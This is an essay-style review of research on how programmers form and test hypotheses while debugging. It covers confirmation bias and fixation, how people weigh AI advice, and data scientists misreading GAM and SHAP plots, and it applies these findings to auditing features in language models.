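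Across all 60 sessions, developers who had a correct hypothesis by the end of the second stage had about five times the odds of fixing the bug, after controlling for the task, their experience and their scores on a short knowledge test. But in 6 of the 20 failed sessions, the developer had also identified the cause by that point. One of these developers understood that the function returned a collection but changed an irrelevant part of the code.

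In the other two tasks, developers received help when they first saw the code. They got two possible fault locations in one task and two hypotheses, with instructions for testing them, in the other. The first item in each pair was always wrong and the second was right.

| Help received | Sessions in which the developer fixed the bug |
|---|---|
| None | 11 of 20 |
| Two possible fault locations | 13 of 20 |
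| Two possible hypotheses | 16 of 20 |

Giving developers fault locations had no detectable effect on whether they fixed the bug (p = 0.67), and it did not lead to more correct hypotheses. By the third stage, 60 percent of the developers with fault locations held the correct hypothesis, compared with 75 percent of those without help. Offering hypotheses did improve success (p = 0.039). The success rate rose from 55 to 80 percent, or to about one and a half times as high. Alaboudi and LaToza describe developers who received hypotheses as six times more likely to fix the bug, but that figure is an odds ratio (6.24). It is also imprecise, since the standard error they report implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.1 to 35.

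Some developers said the locations narrowed their search but did not tell them what was wrong. That makes sense for the browser function, because a developer who doesn't know that it returns a collection can look at the faulty line and see nothing unusual. The programs were also so short that there was little to narrow down, and locations might be more useful in a large program. The hypotheses were unusually good. The researchers took the correct ones from Stack Overflow answers that solved the problem, and the developers only had to choose between two explanations. A tool that ranked the right hypothesis eighth out of ten might help much less.

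Most research on debugging tools has nevertheless concentrated on finding fault locations, as Alaboudi (2023), in *Hypothesis-Based Debuggers*, points out.

### How the assignment changes the search

What programmers look for also depends on what they think their job is. In a study of programmers' foraging diets, Piorkowski and colleagues classified the goals of nine professional developers and found that 58 percent of their foraging fell into distinct patterns, most of which earlier research had not described. The developers used different strategies for different kinds of goal. *Reactive Information Foraging* (Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues, 2012) reported an earlier experiment with software that recommended places in the code to visit. Developers found low-momentum recommendations more useful than high-momentum ones, which the researchers took as a sign that goals changed quickly and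 often.

In the experiment on fixing and learning, Piorkowski and colleagues gave 11 computer science students the same bug report about jEdit, a text editor with 98,652 lines of code, and 30 minutes to work on it. Only the assignment differed, with six students told to fix the bug and five told to learn enough to help someone else fix it. The two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of information they said they wanted (p = 0.11), and students in both groups searched for the words "delete lines" from the bug report.

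The two groups made their choices in different places (p = 0.002). Those fixing the bug chose more often from a stack trace, a list of the exact lines the program was executing when an error occurred. Those learning about it chose more often from search results and the project's file list, which show how the code is organised. One student in the fixing group said he was in a hurry and wanted to avoid "that really high level architectural stuff". About 45 percent of the learners' choices involved cues from the program's output, compared with 28 percent in the fixing group, whose output cues came mostly from error traces and variable values.

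The groups also differed in what worked. When learners switched to an entirely different kind of cue from one choice to the next, 4 of 9 choices gave them what they wanted, compared with 1 of 17 when they kept at least one of the same kinds. The fixing group succeeded in 1 of 12 choices after switching and 5 of 23 after staying. All four of the learners' successes after switching came from two students, so this is weak support for a rule about when to switch. The difference in where the groups started is better supported. It suggests that in an audit, someone told to remove an unwanted behaviour may go straight to the features active on the failing examples, while someone told to explain it may look more widely.

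### Debugging their own code

All the programmers in the think-aloud study and the students in the jEdit study were working on unfamiliar code that they would never have to maintain. *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (Li and Coblenz, 2026) studied developers working on their own code. The researchers observed seven professionals and analysed recordings of five more who broadcast their work online. The twelve developers worked on 17 debugging tasks over 11 hours.

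None of the developers stated a formal hypothesis. They kept track of what they didn't know and voiced what the researchers call speculations, which were often too vague to test. One developer, trying to find out why part of a web page wasn't filling itself in, mentioned conflicting components, a faulty submit function, a problem with a parser on the server and a bad connection. The developer did not check these straight away, "to try to not to jump to conclusions", but worked methodically from the visible page down towards the server. The cause eventually turned out to be an operator in the code, which was unrelated to most of the speculations.

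Some debugging methods don't require a hypothesis about the cause. One developer was working on a program of over a million lines and knew less than 5 percent of it. The developer spent 52 minutes looking for the change that had introduced the bug, partly with a tool called git bisect. Git bisect tests a version halfway through the program's history, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats the process on the other half. With 1,000 versions, this takes about ten tests. After further work, the developer discovered that the latest version already contained a fix.

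Li and Coblenz call this approach knowledge avoidance, because developers try to learn just enough to fix the bug. It may also explain why developers say in interviews that they form and test hypotheses, while observers see less of this. Developers do have ideas that guide them, but many are too vague to test, or there are too many to test one by one. In an earlier study that Li and Coblenz summarise, 12 people debugged the same slow database. The observers recorded 832 fifteen-second intervals of reading code and 79 of stating or testing a hypothesis.

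Trying a fix can also test a hypothesis. In 9 of the 17 tasks, developers tried a first fix and then went back to working out the cause. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026) describes 89 debugging episodes, lasting from five seconds to two hours, in which developers continually edited and ran their code. A developer who changes one line and reruns the program may be testing an idea without saying it aloud, so neither a transcript nor a count of hypotheses would include the test.

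The developers debugging their own code spent 57 percent of their time working out what was wrong and only 13 percent writing the fix. In contrast, the two IBM programmers the researchers studied closely spent most of their time fixing in three of four sessions. The finding that three-quarters of hypothesis statements came during fixing may therefore not apply to more familiar code.

### Debugging with an AI assistant

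Li and Coblenz excluded streams in which AI did most of the debugging, but some of the developers they observed still asked an AI model for help. One developer asked a model what a piece of formatting code did instead of reading the documentation. The model's attempts at a fix did not work, so the developer had to write one by hand.

*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) found that developers working with an AI agent tended to do more debugging and testing than writing code. When they debug, they have to explain the behaviour of code they did not write. *Theory of Troubleshooting* reviews two studies in which AI tools made it easier for developers to get started, but the generated code was harder to troubleshoot. Better agents will leave fewer bugs, but developers won't necessarily understand the code any better.

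*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) measured that understanding separately. Ten experienced developers worked on unfamiliar code with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and the researchers then scored how well each could explain the solution. For eight of them, the explanation score agreed with the test results. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, and the other passed few but explained it well. The kinds of user who most often asked Copilot to check its own work spent the least time testing it themselves. Ten people are too few to estimate how common such mismatches are, but they show that a working fix is poor evidence that the developer had a correct hypothesis.

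Tests can also pass when the fault remains. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) call a fix valid if the program runs and the observed failures are gone, and correct only if the underlying fault is gone too. A programmer could make a valid fix by adding a special case for each failing example. The researchers randomly assigned programmers to debug with or without language models. To avoid being misled by fixes that were only valid, they had everyone check their answers with a program prover, which tests code mathematically against a written specification without running it. Some results suggested to them that language models "favor the diligent".

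AI systems can also be built to consider more hypotheses than people usually do. The system in *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (2026) first selects pieces of code that may be relevant to a bug report. For each piece, a language model proposes a possible cause and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Agents then test these hypotheses by following the links between methods. The system considers more hypotheses than the two a typical developer had in Alaboudi and LaToza's experiment, but it starts with none about code it did not select.

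### Does the cue or the hypothesis lead?

The ratio of about four to one in the think-aloud study does not mean that cues have four times as much influence as hypotheses. The researchers classified hypotheses more strictly. When the programmer said "there we go!" on seeing getTitle, they recorded only scent, but he presumably thought that the handling of titles had something to do with the garbled headlines, and Brooks might well have called that a hypothesis. Lawrance and colleagues also acknowledge that people may find it easier to talk about what they are looking for, which is tied to actions on the screen, than about what they suspect.

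After each spoken hypothesis, they ranked the places a programmer might go next by how closely the code matched the words of the hypothesis, and separately by how closely it matched the words of the bug report. On average, the programmer's actual destination ranked about 50 places higher using the bug report. The result is useful for designing software to predict navigation, but we can infer little from it about what programmers were thinking. People say things like "Where is that?", which someone watching the screen can understand but a program that only matches words can't.

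The two main studies also measured different things. The think-aloud study recorded where programmers went in the code, but not whether following cues led them to the bug. Alaboudi and LaToza measured whether developers fixed the bug, but in programs so short that there was almost no code to navigate.

A case from their preliminary work shows how the two influences combine. A developer building a face-detection program during a live broadcast got the error message "undefined reference to cv". He pasted part of it into a search engine and spent about 20 minutes trying suggestions such as checking for typos and changing compilers. Then two viewers suggested that he had not linked the OpenCV library correctly. He searched for "link to openCv", found the relevant instructions and fixed the problem. The viewers' hypothesis led him to a new query, which turned up better cues. In the getTitle case,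 the influence ran the other way, because a name the programmer came across changed his idea of what was wrong.

The evidence best fits the view that cues have more influence on what programmers click next, while hypotheses determine which questions they ask and what they recognise as an answer. A direct test would give two groups the same large program with different starting hypotheses and log what they opened. If both groups followed the same path, the cues would be determining where they went. Studies of cognitive biases in developers' daily work address the related problem of people keeping hypotheses they should drop.

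### Where a model's internals differ from code

A programmer's hypothesis can lead to a line of code that is visibly wrong. Someone who suspects the browser function can look up what it returns, compare that with the code and see the mistake. Features have no such documentation. The nearest equivalent for an auditor who suspects one is to suppress it and see whether the unwanted behaviour stops, but this may show only that the fix is valid in Huang and colleagues' sense. The housing auditor's first test, deleting the apologies, had the same weakness.

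Knowledge avoidance is also riskier with a model. Programmers can ignore most of a large program because other programmers divided it into parts with names and defined jobs. Training doesn't guarantee such a division, so the effect of one feature may depend on others that the auditor never opened. Searching through versions is less informative too. If developers saved copies of the model during training, an auditor could use the halving method to find roughly when a behaviour appeared. But the training between two copies may have altered every weight, whereas a change to a program may be only a few lines that someone can read.

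Programmers can also draw on many causes of bugs that other people have confirmed. One developer in Li and Coblenz's study recognised an error that junior colleagues couldn't fix, guessed that the versions of some libraries didn't match, and found the solution with a web search. The correct hypotheses in Alaboudi and LaToza's experiment came from a similar collection of known causes. Auditors of language models have far fewer confirmed explanations to use, so a tool that suggests hypotheses to auditors would have to generate most of them from scratch.

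A ranked table of features is more like a list of fault locations. It suggests where an auditor should look but doesn't explain why the model behaves as it does. Fault locations made no detectable difference in the experiment, but those programs had about 40 lines, and an auditor facing ten thousand features has much more to gain from a shorter list.

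## Why do people hold on to a wrong hypothesis?

The IBM programmers who debugged RSSOwl mostly modified their existing hypotheses, and some of those changes may have been attempts to save a failing idea. Psychologists would count such attempts as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes.

The term covers several habits. Suppose an auditor thinks that a feature detects deception. If the auditor opens only texts in which someone deceives someone else, the search is biased. If the feature is active on a sincere apology and the auditor decides that the apology must be insincere, the reading is biased. An auditor can also choose texts fairly and read them correctly but stop after four, before a contrary one turns up. Impatience or lack of time can cause this even when the auditor has no preference for the hypothesis. An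 auditor following the leaving rule from foraging theory would also stop early if new examples seemed to repeat old ones.

### Wason's number task

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes the best-known experiment on biased search. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, the students wrote down their own sets of three numbers, with a reason for each set, and Wason told them whether each one fitted. He asked them to use as few sets as they could, but to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

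Most students started with something narrower, such as "numbers that increase by two". They tried sets like 8, 10, 12 and got a "yes" each time. But every set that increases by two also increases, so no such set could get a "no". To find the mistake, a student had to try a set that broke the suspected rule, such as 2, 4, 7, and get an unexpected "yes".

Six students gave the right rule at their first announcement, 22 gave a wrong one and one never announced any. Wason compared each student's sets with the ideas the student had written down. The ratio of sets that contradicted those ideas to sets that agreed with them averaged 1.79 for the six who were right and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. The six also tried more sets before announcing a rule, 8 on average compared with 3.7 for the others. Because the students who were wrong both searched in a more biased way and stopped earlier, the experiment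 can't show how much each contributed to their mistakes. Wason had asked for as few sets as possible, which may have encouraged students to stop early.

After students heard that their rule was wrong, the next set of numbers they tried still fitted that rule in 16 of 31 cases. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One of them had proposed an ascending series with regular steps and, when Wason rejected it, offered a longer rule that also amounted to rising numbers with equal gaps. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on a slip in the wording.

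Ten of the 22, however, got the rule right at their second announcement, so a clear "no" was enough to correct them. Wason pointed out that in real life no authority tells us whether our inferences are right. Auditors rarely get a clear "no" either, because there is no such authority for most features in a neural network.

### When looking for a "yes" makes sense

Wason's students tested cases they expected to fit the rule, but this doesn't prove that they wanted to be right. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit the positive test strategy and argue that it is often the best way to discover that a hypothesis is wrong. Whether it works depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. The table shows this for a student who suspects the rule is "increasing by two".

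| True rule | What is wrong with the hypothesis | Sets that can expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | Only sets that break the hypothesis, such as 2, 4, 7 |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | Both kinds: 1, 3, 5 gets an unexpected "no", and 4, 6, 2 an unexpected "yes" |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Only sets that fit the hypothesis, such as 1, 3, 5 |

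Wason had chosen a rule that put his students in the top row. People outside the laboratory usually don't know which row they are in, but they can estimate which kind of test is more likely to catch a mistake. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 texts, and an auditor's hypothesis also picks out 100 texts, but the feature is active on only 50 of them. Testing a text that fits the hypothesis then has a 1 in 2 chance of exposing the mistake. The 50 active texts that the hypothesis misses are scattered among the 9,900 that don't fit it, so testing one of those 9,900 has only a 1 in 198 chance.

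In general, let $p(t)$ be the share of all cases that have the property and $p(h)$ the share that the hypothesis picks out. Let $z^+$ be the chance that a case expected to have the property lacks it, and $z^-$ the chance that a case expected to lack it has it. Klayman and Ha's equation can be written as

$$z^+ = 1 - \frac{p(t)}{p(h)} + z^-\,\frac{1-p(h)}{p(h)}$$

If the hypothesis is about the right size, so that $p(h) = p(t)$, this reduces to

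$$z^+ = z^-\,\frac{1-p(t)}{p(t)}$$

Positive tests are then more likely than negative tests to expose a mistake when fewer than half of all cases have the property. Most features of a sparse autoencoder are active on a tiny fraction of texts, so an auditor who tests a label by writing texts that fit it is usually doing the right thing.

Positive testing fails when the hypothesis is much narrower than the truth, as in Wason's task. About a sixth of all sets of three numbers are in increasing order, which is few enough to favour positive tests if the hypothesis covers about as many sets. But the hypothesis that the numbers increase by exactly two covers far fewer. Positive testing can also fail when more than half of all cases have the property. A positive test is useless if the answer would be the same whether or not the hypothesis is true. Klayman and Ha describe experiments in which people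 had to find out whether someone was an extrovert. Participants often chose to ask what the person would do to liven up a party, a question that introverts and extroverts answer in much the same way.

Using a feature dashboard is another kind of positive test. The dashboard shows texts that activate the feature, and the user checks whether they fit the hypothesis. This can reveal that the feature responds to something outside the hypothesis, at least among its strongest activations, but it misses texts that fit the hypothesis and don't activate the feature, because the dashboard doesn't list them. The earlier study of feature sensitivity found such failures by generating new texts and running the model on them.

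AI agents search much like Wason's students. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the task to eleven language models, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two. Each model could try up to 45 sets of numbers per game. Without special instructions, the models found the rule in 6 to 73 percent of games, and all of them tried more sets that agreed with their current guess than sets that contradicted it. Models that tried a larger share of contradicting sets tended to do better.

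This pattern does not show that positive testing was the main obstacle. With reasoning turned on, three Qwen3 models all found the rule more often, even though the share of contradicting sets fell. Most of the hidden rules were also broad, which puts positive testing at a disadvantage, as in Wason's original task. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the success rates are out of date.

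### What twenty fitting examples are worth

A biased search can feel thorough because it produces so much agreement. Suppose the auditor considers two explanations equally likely: the feature detects deception, or it detects fiction about lying. The auditor reads the 20 strongest examples, and in every one somebody deceives somebody. Each example had a 0.95 chance of showing deception if the feature detects deception, and a 0.90 chance if it detects fiction about lying, since such fiction is full of deception.

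Bayes's rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence $e$ on the odds between the deception hypothesis $D$ and the fiction hypothesis $F$:

$$\frac{P(D \mid e)}{P(F \mid e)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(e \mid D)}{P(e \mid F)}$$

Each example that fits the deception hypothesis multiplies its odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the examples are independent, 20 of them multiply the odds by about 2.95, which raises the hypothesis's probability from 50 to 75 percent.

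Now suppose the auditor tries a real email in which a seller lies about a car's history. The feature has a 0.9 chance of being active if it detects deception and a 0.1 chance if it detects fiction about lying. This test discriminates between the two hypotheses, so one result can outweigh all 20 examples.

| Evidence | Probability that the feature detects deception |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 20 fitting examples | 75% |
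| 19 fitting examples and one that doesn't fit | 58% |
| The email alone, with the feature active | 90% |
| 20 fitting examples, then the email with the feature inactive | 25% |

If the feature is active on the email, the auditor learns as much from that one result as from 41 fitting examples. The examples probably provide even less evidence than the table suggests, because a dashboard's strongest examples often resemble each other. If the 20 passages provide only as much evidence as five independent ones, they raise the probability to just 57 percent.

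People overrate examples that fit their hypothesis when they ask only how well that hypothesis explains them. The deception hypothesis predicts about 19 fitting examples out of 20 and the rival predicts 18, so finding such examples is only weak evidence for deception over the rival.

The email is also a positive test, because the auditor expects the feature to be active on it. It is useful because the rival hypothesis predicts that the feature will be inactive. Another short story about a liar would also be a positive test, but both hypotheses predict that the feature will be active on it. An auditor who has never thought of the rival hypothesis has no reason to choose the email over the story, so failing to imagine alternatives can look exactly like wanting to be right.

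### Anchoring and fixation in daily work

Anchoring means starting from an initial idea or number and adjusting it too little when new information arrives. For example, an auditor is anchored if they are 90 percent sure of a label, see evidence that should lower their confidence to 50 percent, and lower it only to 75. Fixation means continuing to work on one idea without seriously considering alternatives. A fixated auditor might spend an afternoon rewording deceptive emails without asking whether the feature is about deception. Fixation is premature if it starts before the auditor has considered or tested any alternatives.

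In *A Tale from the Trenches*, Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues (2020) looked for these and other biases in ordinary programming. They watched 10 developers at an American software start-up do their normal work while thinking aloud, for up to an hour each. The median developer had two years of experience. The researchers divided the recordings into 2,084 actions, such as reading, editing or running code, and noted which ones the developer later undid, redid or discarded. They then labelled each action with any biases they thought it showed.

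Of the 1,104 reversed actions, 759 (69 percent) had at least one bias label, compared with 194 of the 980 other actions (20 percent). Reversed actions with a bias label took up more than a third of the recorded time. The abstract of a shorter version, *Cognitive Biases in Software Development* (2022), gives about 70 percent as the share of all observed actions with a bias label, but that figure applies only to reversed actions. The share for all actions was 46 percent.

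The researchers sorted 28 biases into ten categories. An action could belong to more than one.

| Category | What the developer does | Labelled actions later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation | Keeps to an initial assumption despite new evidence | 428 of 477 |
| Convenience | Takes the quickest or simplest route | 198 of 245 |
| Subconscious action | Leaves the judgement to a tool or website | 76 of 76 |
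| Optimism | Trusts a solution too soon | 72 of 73 |
| Preconceptions | Acts on a ready-made idea of the task | 69 of 115 |
| Ownership | Prefers their own code | 65 of 77 |
| Resort to default | Uses whatever is already there | 62 of 62 |
| Blissful ignorance | Assumes that everything is working despite signs that it isn't | 43 of 44 |
| Memory | Relies on what comes to mind most easily | 33 of 43 |
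| Superficial selection | Chooses by appearance | 8 of 8 |

Fixation, which includes anchoring in this scheme, was by far the most common bias. The researchers noticed it especially during debugging, when developers made small changes and checked the results quickly. One developer reversed 91 actions, over almost 12 minutes, because he was convinced that a query's syntax was causing an error. While debugging a query that returned nothing, the same developer tried five changes without noticing that his programming environment had stopped working. After restarting it, he had to try all five again. An auditor would be making the same mistake if they kept adjusting a prompt without noticing that the tool was showing results from an earlier run.

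Strictly defined, confirmation bias belongs to the preconceptions category, which had the lowest reversal rate. By this measure, developers lost much more work by sticking with one idea than by looking selectively for evidence to support it.

The bias labels are the weakest part of the study. Three of the researchers assigned them by discussion until they agreed. They reported how well their initial independent labels matched for types of action, such as reading or editing, but gave no such figure for the biases. They also describe no step that kept them from knowing how an episode ended. An observer may see five attempts at the same idea as persistence if the idea works but as fixation if it fails. Some of the definitions also include failure. Optimism, for example, covers "false assumptions and premature conclusions", so we would expect developers to reverse most optimistic actions, and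 they reversed 72 of 73.

The statistical test treated the 2,084 actions as independent, though they came from 10 people, often in long runs such as the 91 actions above. The study is good evidence that developers regularly spend many minutes on a wrong idea, and it shows what this looks like. It is much weaker evidence that biases cause 70 percent of wasted work. To test this, researchers would need coders to label each action without seeing what happened next.

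### Questioning an AI after a first guess

Two experiments published in 2025 avoid the problem of labels by asking people to record their beliefs before and after seeing new evidence. The participants were crowd workers and freelancers who judged an AI's answers, not its internals.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies with questions that most people can't answer from general knowledge. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-option questions and gave the probability that they were right. They then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, typically about seven minutes per question, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of each person's four, and participants knew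 that it was right most of the time.

People revised their first guesses. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, and the average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from about 0.53 to 0.81. But accepting that answer every time would have made them right on 75 percent of the questions. They moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong, partly because some of them got the model to contradict itself. In other cases, the model happened to support the right answer this time, so their caution didn't always come from good questioning.

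Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. The arguments did not improve overall accuracy (p = 0.43), though in an exploratory analysis, participants who read them were more accurate when the model was wrong. Telling participants about a possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference either.

In Study 2, people had more time and could use outside sources. The 106 participants, all freelancers in the United Kingdom, each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they recorded one probability before reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, a second after reading them, and a third after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right on 75 percent of the questions. Half the participants also received a list of points to research, written by the model. The list did not help, as those who had it were right 73 percent of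 the time and the others 74 percent (p = 0.19). Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73 percent.

On average, participants became more confident in the AI's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have raised their confidence whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. This could have happened with a question that asked for the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. Both options began with the same words for "At the funeral, I", and the AI included those words in its list of points. Looking them up could confirm part of the AI's explanation but could not help participants choose between the options.

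Another possible explanation, besides biased reading, is that the model may have been wrong on questions where the easiest evidence to find online is misleading, so an unbiased reader would also have become more confident. To test which explanation is right, researchers could show some people the AI's answer and others the opposite answer to the same question. If both groups became more confident in the answer they saw, the starting belief would be responsible.

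The other experiment found more resistance to changing a first choice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. The 283 participants in their analysis each judged 15 students from a table of grades, family background and debts. For each student, they made a first choice, saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 73 percent of the time, and then made a final choice. Depending on the group, the suggestion came with no explanation or with one that highlighted the most important data, showed it in a bar chart or described it in text.

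When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched their answers 42.9 percent of the time, and overall accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 percent. They could partly tell good suggestions from bad ones, since they switched more often when the AI was right (48 percent) than when it was wrong (34 percent). But they still rejected about half of the corrections they needed.

They also looked much less closely at the AI's suggestion when it matched their first choice, spending about half as long (54 percent) on it. A reader who examines only unwelcome evidence is biased, even if each individual judgement is fair. To check whether people were reading, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87 percent of those shown it missed it. The AI had agreed with every participant's first choice in that case, but the case was also the easiest of the set, so participants had little reason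 to study the explanation.

The longer people spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to give it up. Spillner and colleagues think people became attached to choices they had thought about in detail. First choices that took over 20 seconds were no more accurate than those that took under two, so people probably didn't keep the slower choices because they were better. However, the researchers did not assign thinking times at random, and harder cases may have taken longer.

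Several other factors had no clear effect on switching, including highlighted data, time spent on the second choice and subject knowledge. Text explanations and bar charts made people more likely to switch, but didn't necessarily improve their decisions. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text explanations switched 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong. The whole analysis was exploratory because the researchers had designed the study to answer different questions.

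Recchia's participants readily dropped their first answers, while Spillner's usually kept theirs, probably because the two groups were confident about different things to begin with. Recchia's participants knew almost nothing about Lojban or the law of evidence and had heard that the model was usually right, so they held on to their trust in the model instead. Spillner's participants could form their own opinion of a student from the grades. An auditor may be in either position, depending on whether the hypothesis is the auditor's own or comes from a machine-written label.

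### Is it a bias to keep a well-supported belief?

A person with good evidence for a belief should not drop it at the first contrary result. If the auditor is already 95 percent sure that the feature detects deception and it then stays inactive on the seller's email, Bayes's rule reduces the probability to 68 percent. The auditor is right to keep believing the hypothesis, and an observer who calls this fixation is mistaken. Klayman and Ha similarly point out that when an experiment's results are unreliable, a contrary result is only some evidence against a hypothesis, and a favourable one is some evidence for it. The favourable result can even be more informative if the hypothesis seemed unlikely to begin with.

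This objection weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. It is a serious problem for the field study of developers, because the observers had no measure of how much support a developer's idea had at the time. It also applies to the questions about law and Lojban, where trusting the model was a good policy overall and failed only on the quarter of questions the model got wrong. But an auditor's job is to find such cases, so a habit that works well on average may be unsuitable for an audit.

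The objection does not excuse Wason's students, because their evidence was weaker than they thought. They had tried fewer than four sets on average, and most of the answers would have been the same under many other rules. The objection also doesn't explain why some of them proposed a rule again after hearing that it was wrong. Keeping a belief is reasonable when it has passed tests it could have failed and when contrary results still lower one's confidence. The auditor who goes from 95 to 68 percent has taken the email into account, unlike one who stays at 95 percent because the seller's lie "wasn't a typical deception."

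Many hypotheses about neural networks are so vague that they are hard to prove wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates causal and mechanistic research above work that mainly builds intuitions, but describes the hypotheses in that research as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists validating explanations without depending on researchers' intuition as an unsolved problem. For example, the hypothesis "This feature is related to deception" fits activity on lies, apologies, crime novels and warnings about fraud. An auditor could collect fifty examples that fit and feel that the hypothesis was well supported, although hardly any text that activated the feature would have counted against it.

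## Do data scientists read explanation plots correctly?

GAM and SHAP plots have numbered axes with documented meanings, so researchers can check whether a reader has understood them. In the best-known check, Kaur and colleagues (2020) deliberately damaged data and gave people plots of models trained on it. Later studies added elements that theirs lacked, including a comparison group that worked without plots.

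### Six issues in a table of incomes

Kaur and colleagues asked six data scientists at a large technology company what goes wrong in their daily work, then built six of these issues into a task about 1994 US census records. To imitate missing values that someone had filled in badly, they set the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as described earlier.

To illustrate the distortion with invented numbers, suppose the records include 2,500 high earners and 250 people who are really 38, 80 of whom are high earners. Changing the ages of 250 high earners to 38 adds about 242 people to that age group, all of them high earners. The share of high earners at 38 jumps from 32 to 65 percent, while the shares at 37 and 39 barely change. A model trained on these records learns the jump as if it were real.

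Eleven data scientists explored the data and a trained model, six with GAM plots and five with SHAP. They had a printed tutorial and could run their own code. The researchers then asked them a question about each issue.

| Issue | How it appeared in the task | People who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes over time | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
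| Too little evidence for debugging | A request to improve the model using 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |
| Missing values | The false ages of 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education, included both as a name and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours, cut into four wide bands | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate kinds of work | 1 of 11 |

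The paper reports that participants found an average of 2.5 issues each, although these counts add up to 29, or 2.6 each. They found some issues far more often than others. They could recognise the first two from the question and general knowledge. The other four required them to notice something odd in the data or a plot, which they did in only 11 of 44 chances, even with the researchers' lenient scoring. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

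One participant saw the spike at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participant read the plot correctly, since the model did predict higher incomes at 38, but wrongly assumed that the same was true of people.

Another participant ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and concluded "All's good!" But the test used the same damaged records as the model, so it would probably have agreed whether or not the ages were real. Counting the people of each age would have been more useful, since an unexplained excess of people aged exactly 38 suggests a fault in the data.

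### The survey with rearranged names

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and models. The participants couldn't run code, so they saw the results of commands that people in the first study had commonly used. About half saw the tools' real charts. The other 97 saw altered versions of two kinds of chart, one showing overall importance and the other explaining single predictions. The researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs in these charts so that the least important ones appeared to matter most.

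People who saw the rearranged names were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they were paying some attention to the charts' contents. But they were about as likely as the others to consider the explanations reasonable, and no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. They also rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all conditions, roughly two-thirds of participants rated it favourably for deployment.

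The result on suspicion is weak evidence, because few people in either group voiced suspicion and the survey could easily have missed a small difference. The deployment ratings are more worrying, because they suggest that someone can have doubts about a model and still be willing to release it.

GAM users answered more of the multiple-choice questions correctly than SHAP users, felt more confident that they understood the plots, and found the task less demanding. When the names were wrong, they also had less confidence in the model. This comparison favours GAMs, but the two groups saw different models as well as different plots. The models were almost equally accurate on test data (90.7 percent for the GAM and 90.4 percent for the other), so a difference in model quality is unlikely to explain the result.

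The most striking failures came when the researchers asked people to describe the axes. In each kind of plot, one axis showed a score.

| What the plot explains | Accurate description of the score | Partly accurate | Repeated the axis title | Did not understand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| The effect of one input | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| Overall importance | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

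People who repeated the title may have known more than they wrote. People in the last column often thought the score was the model's prediction or the person's actual income group. In the earlier SHAP example, education had a share of 0.28 in a woman's prediction. Someone who mistook that share for the prediction would think the model gave her a 28 percent chance of a high income, when it gave her 60 percent.

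### Borrowed trust and invented stories

Some participants relied on the tool's reputation instead of understanding its output. One said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another didn't fully understand SHAP values but assumed that the designers displayed them for a reason. A tool's popularity is some evidence that it calculates what its documentation describes, but no evidence that the ages in a particular dataset are real.

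Data scientists can pass this trust on to other people. Kaur and colleagues asked participants how they would persuade a customer to deploy the model. Some said they would ask the customer to trust their judgement, and others relied on the plots and the stories they had built around them. Hong and colleagues found in interviews that practitioners often use interpretability to build trust between people in an organisation. A colleague or customer may therefore trust a plot on the word of a data scientist who trusts it because the tool is popular.

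The stories could be very convincing. One survey participant thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit. Another combined a college education, a private-sector job, marriage and race into an account that "makes actual sense". The researchers had rearranged the feature names on the second participant's charts, so this person was explaining a made-up order of importance.

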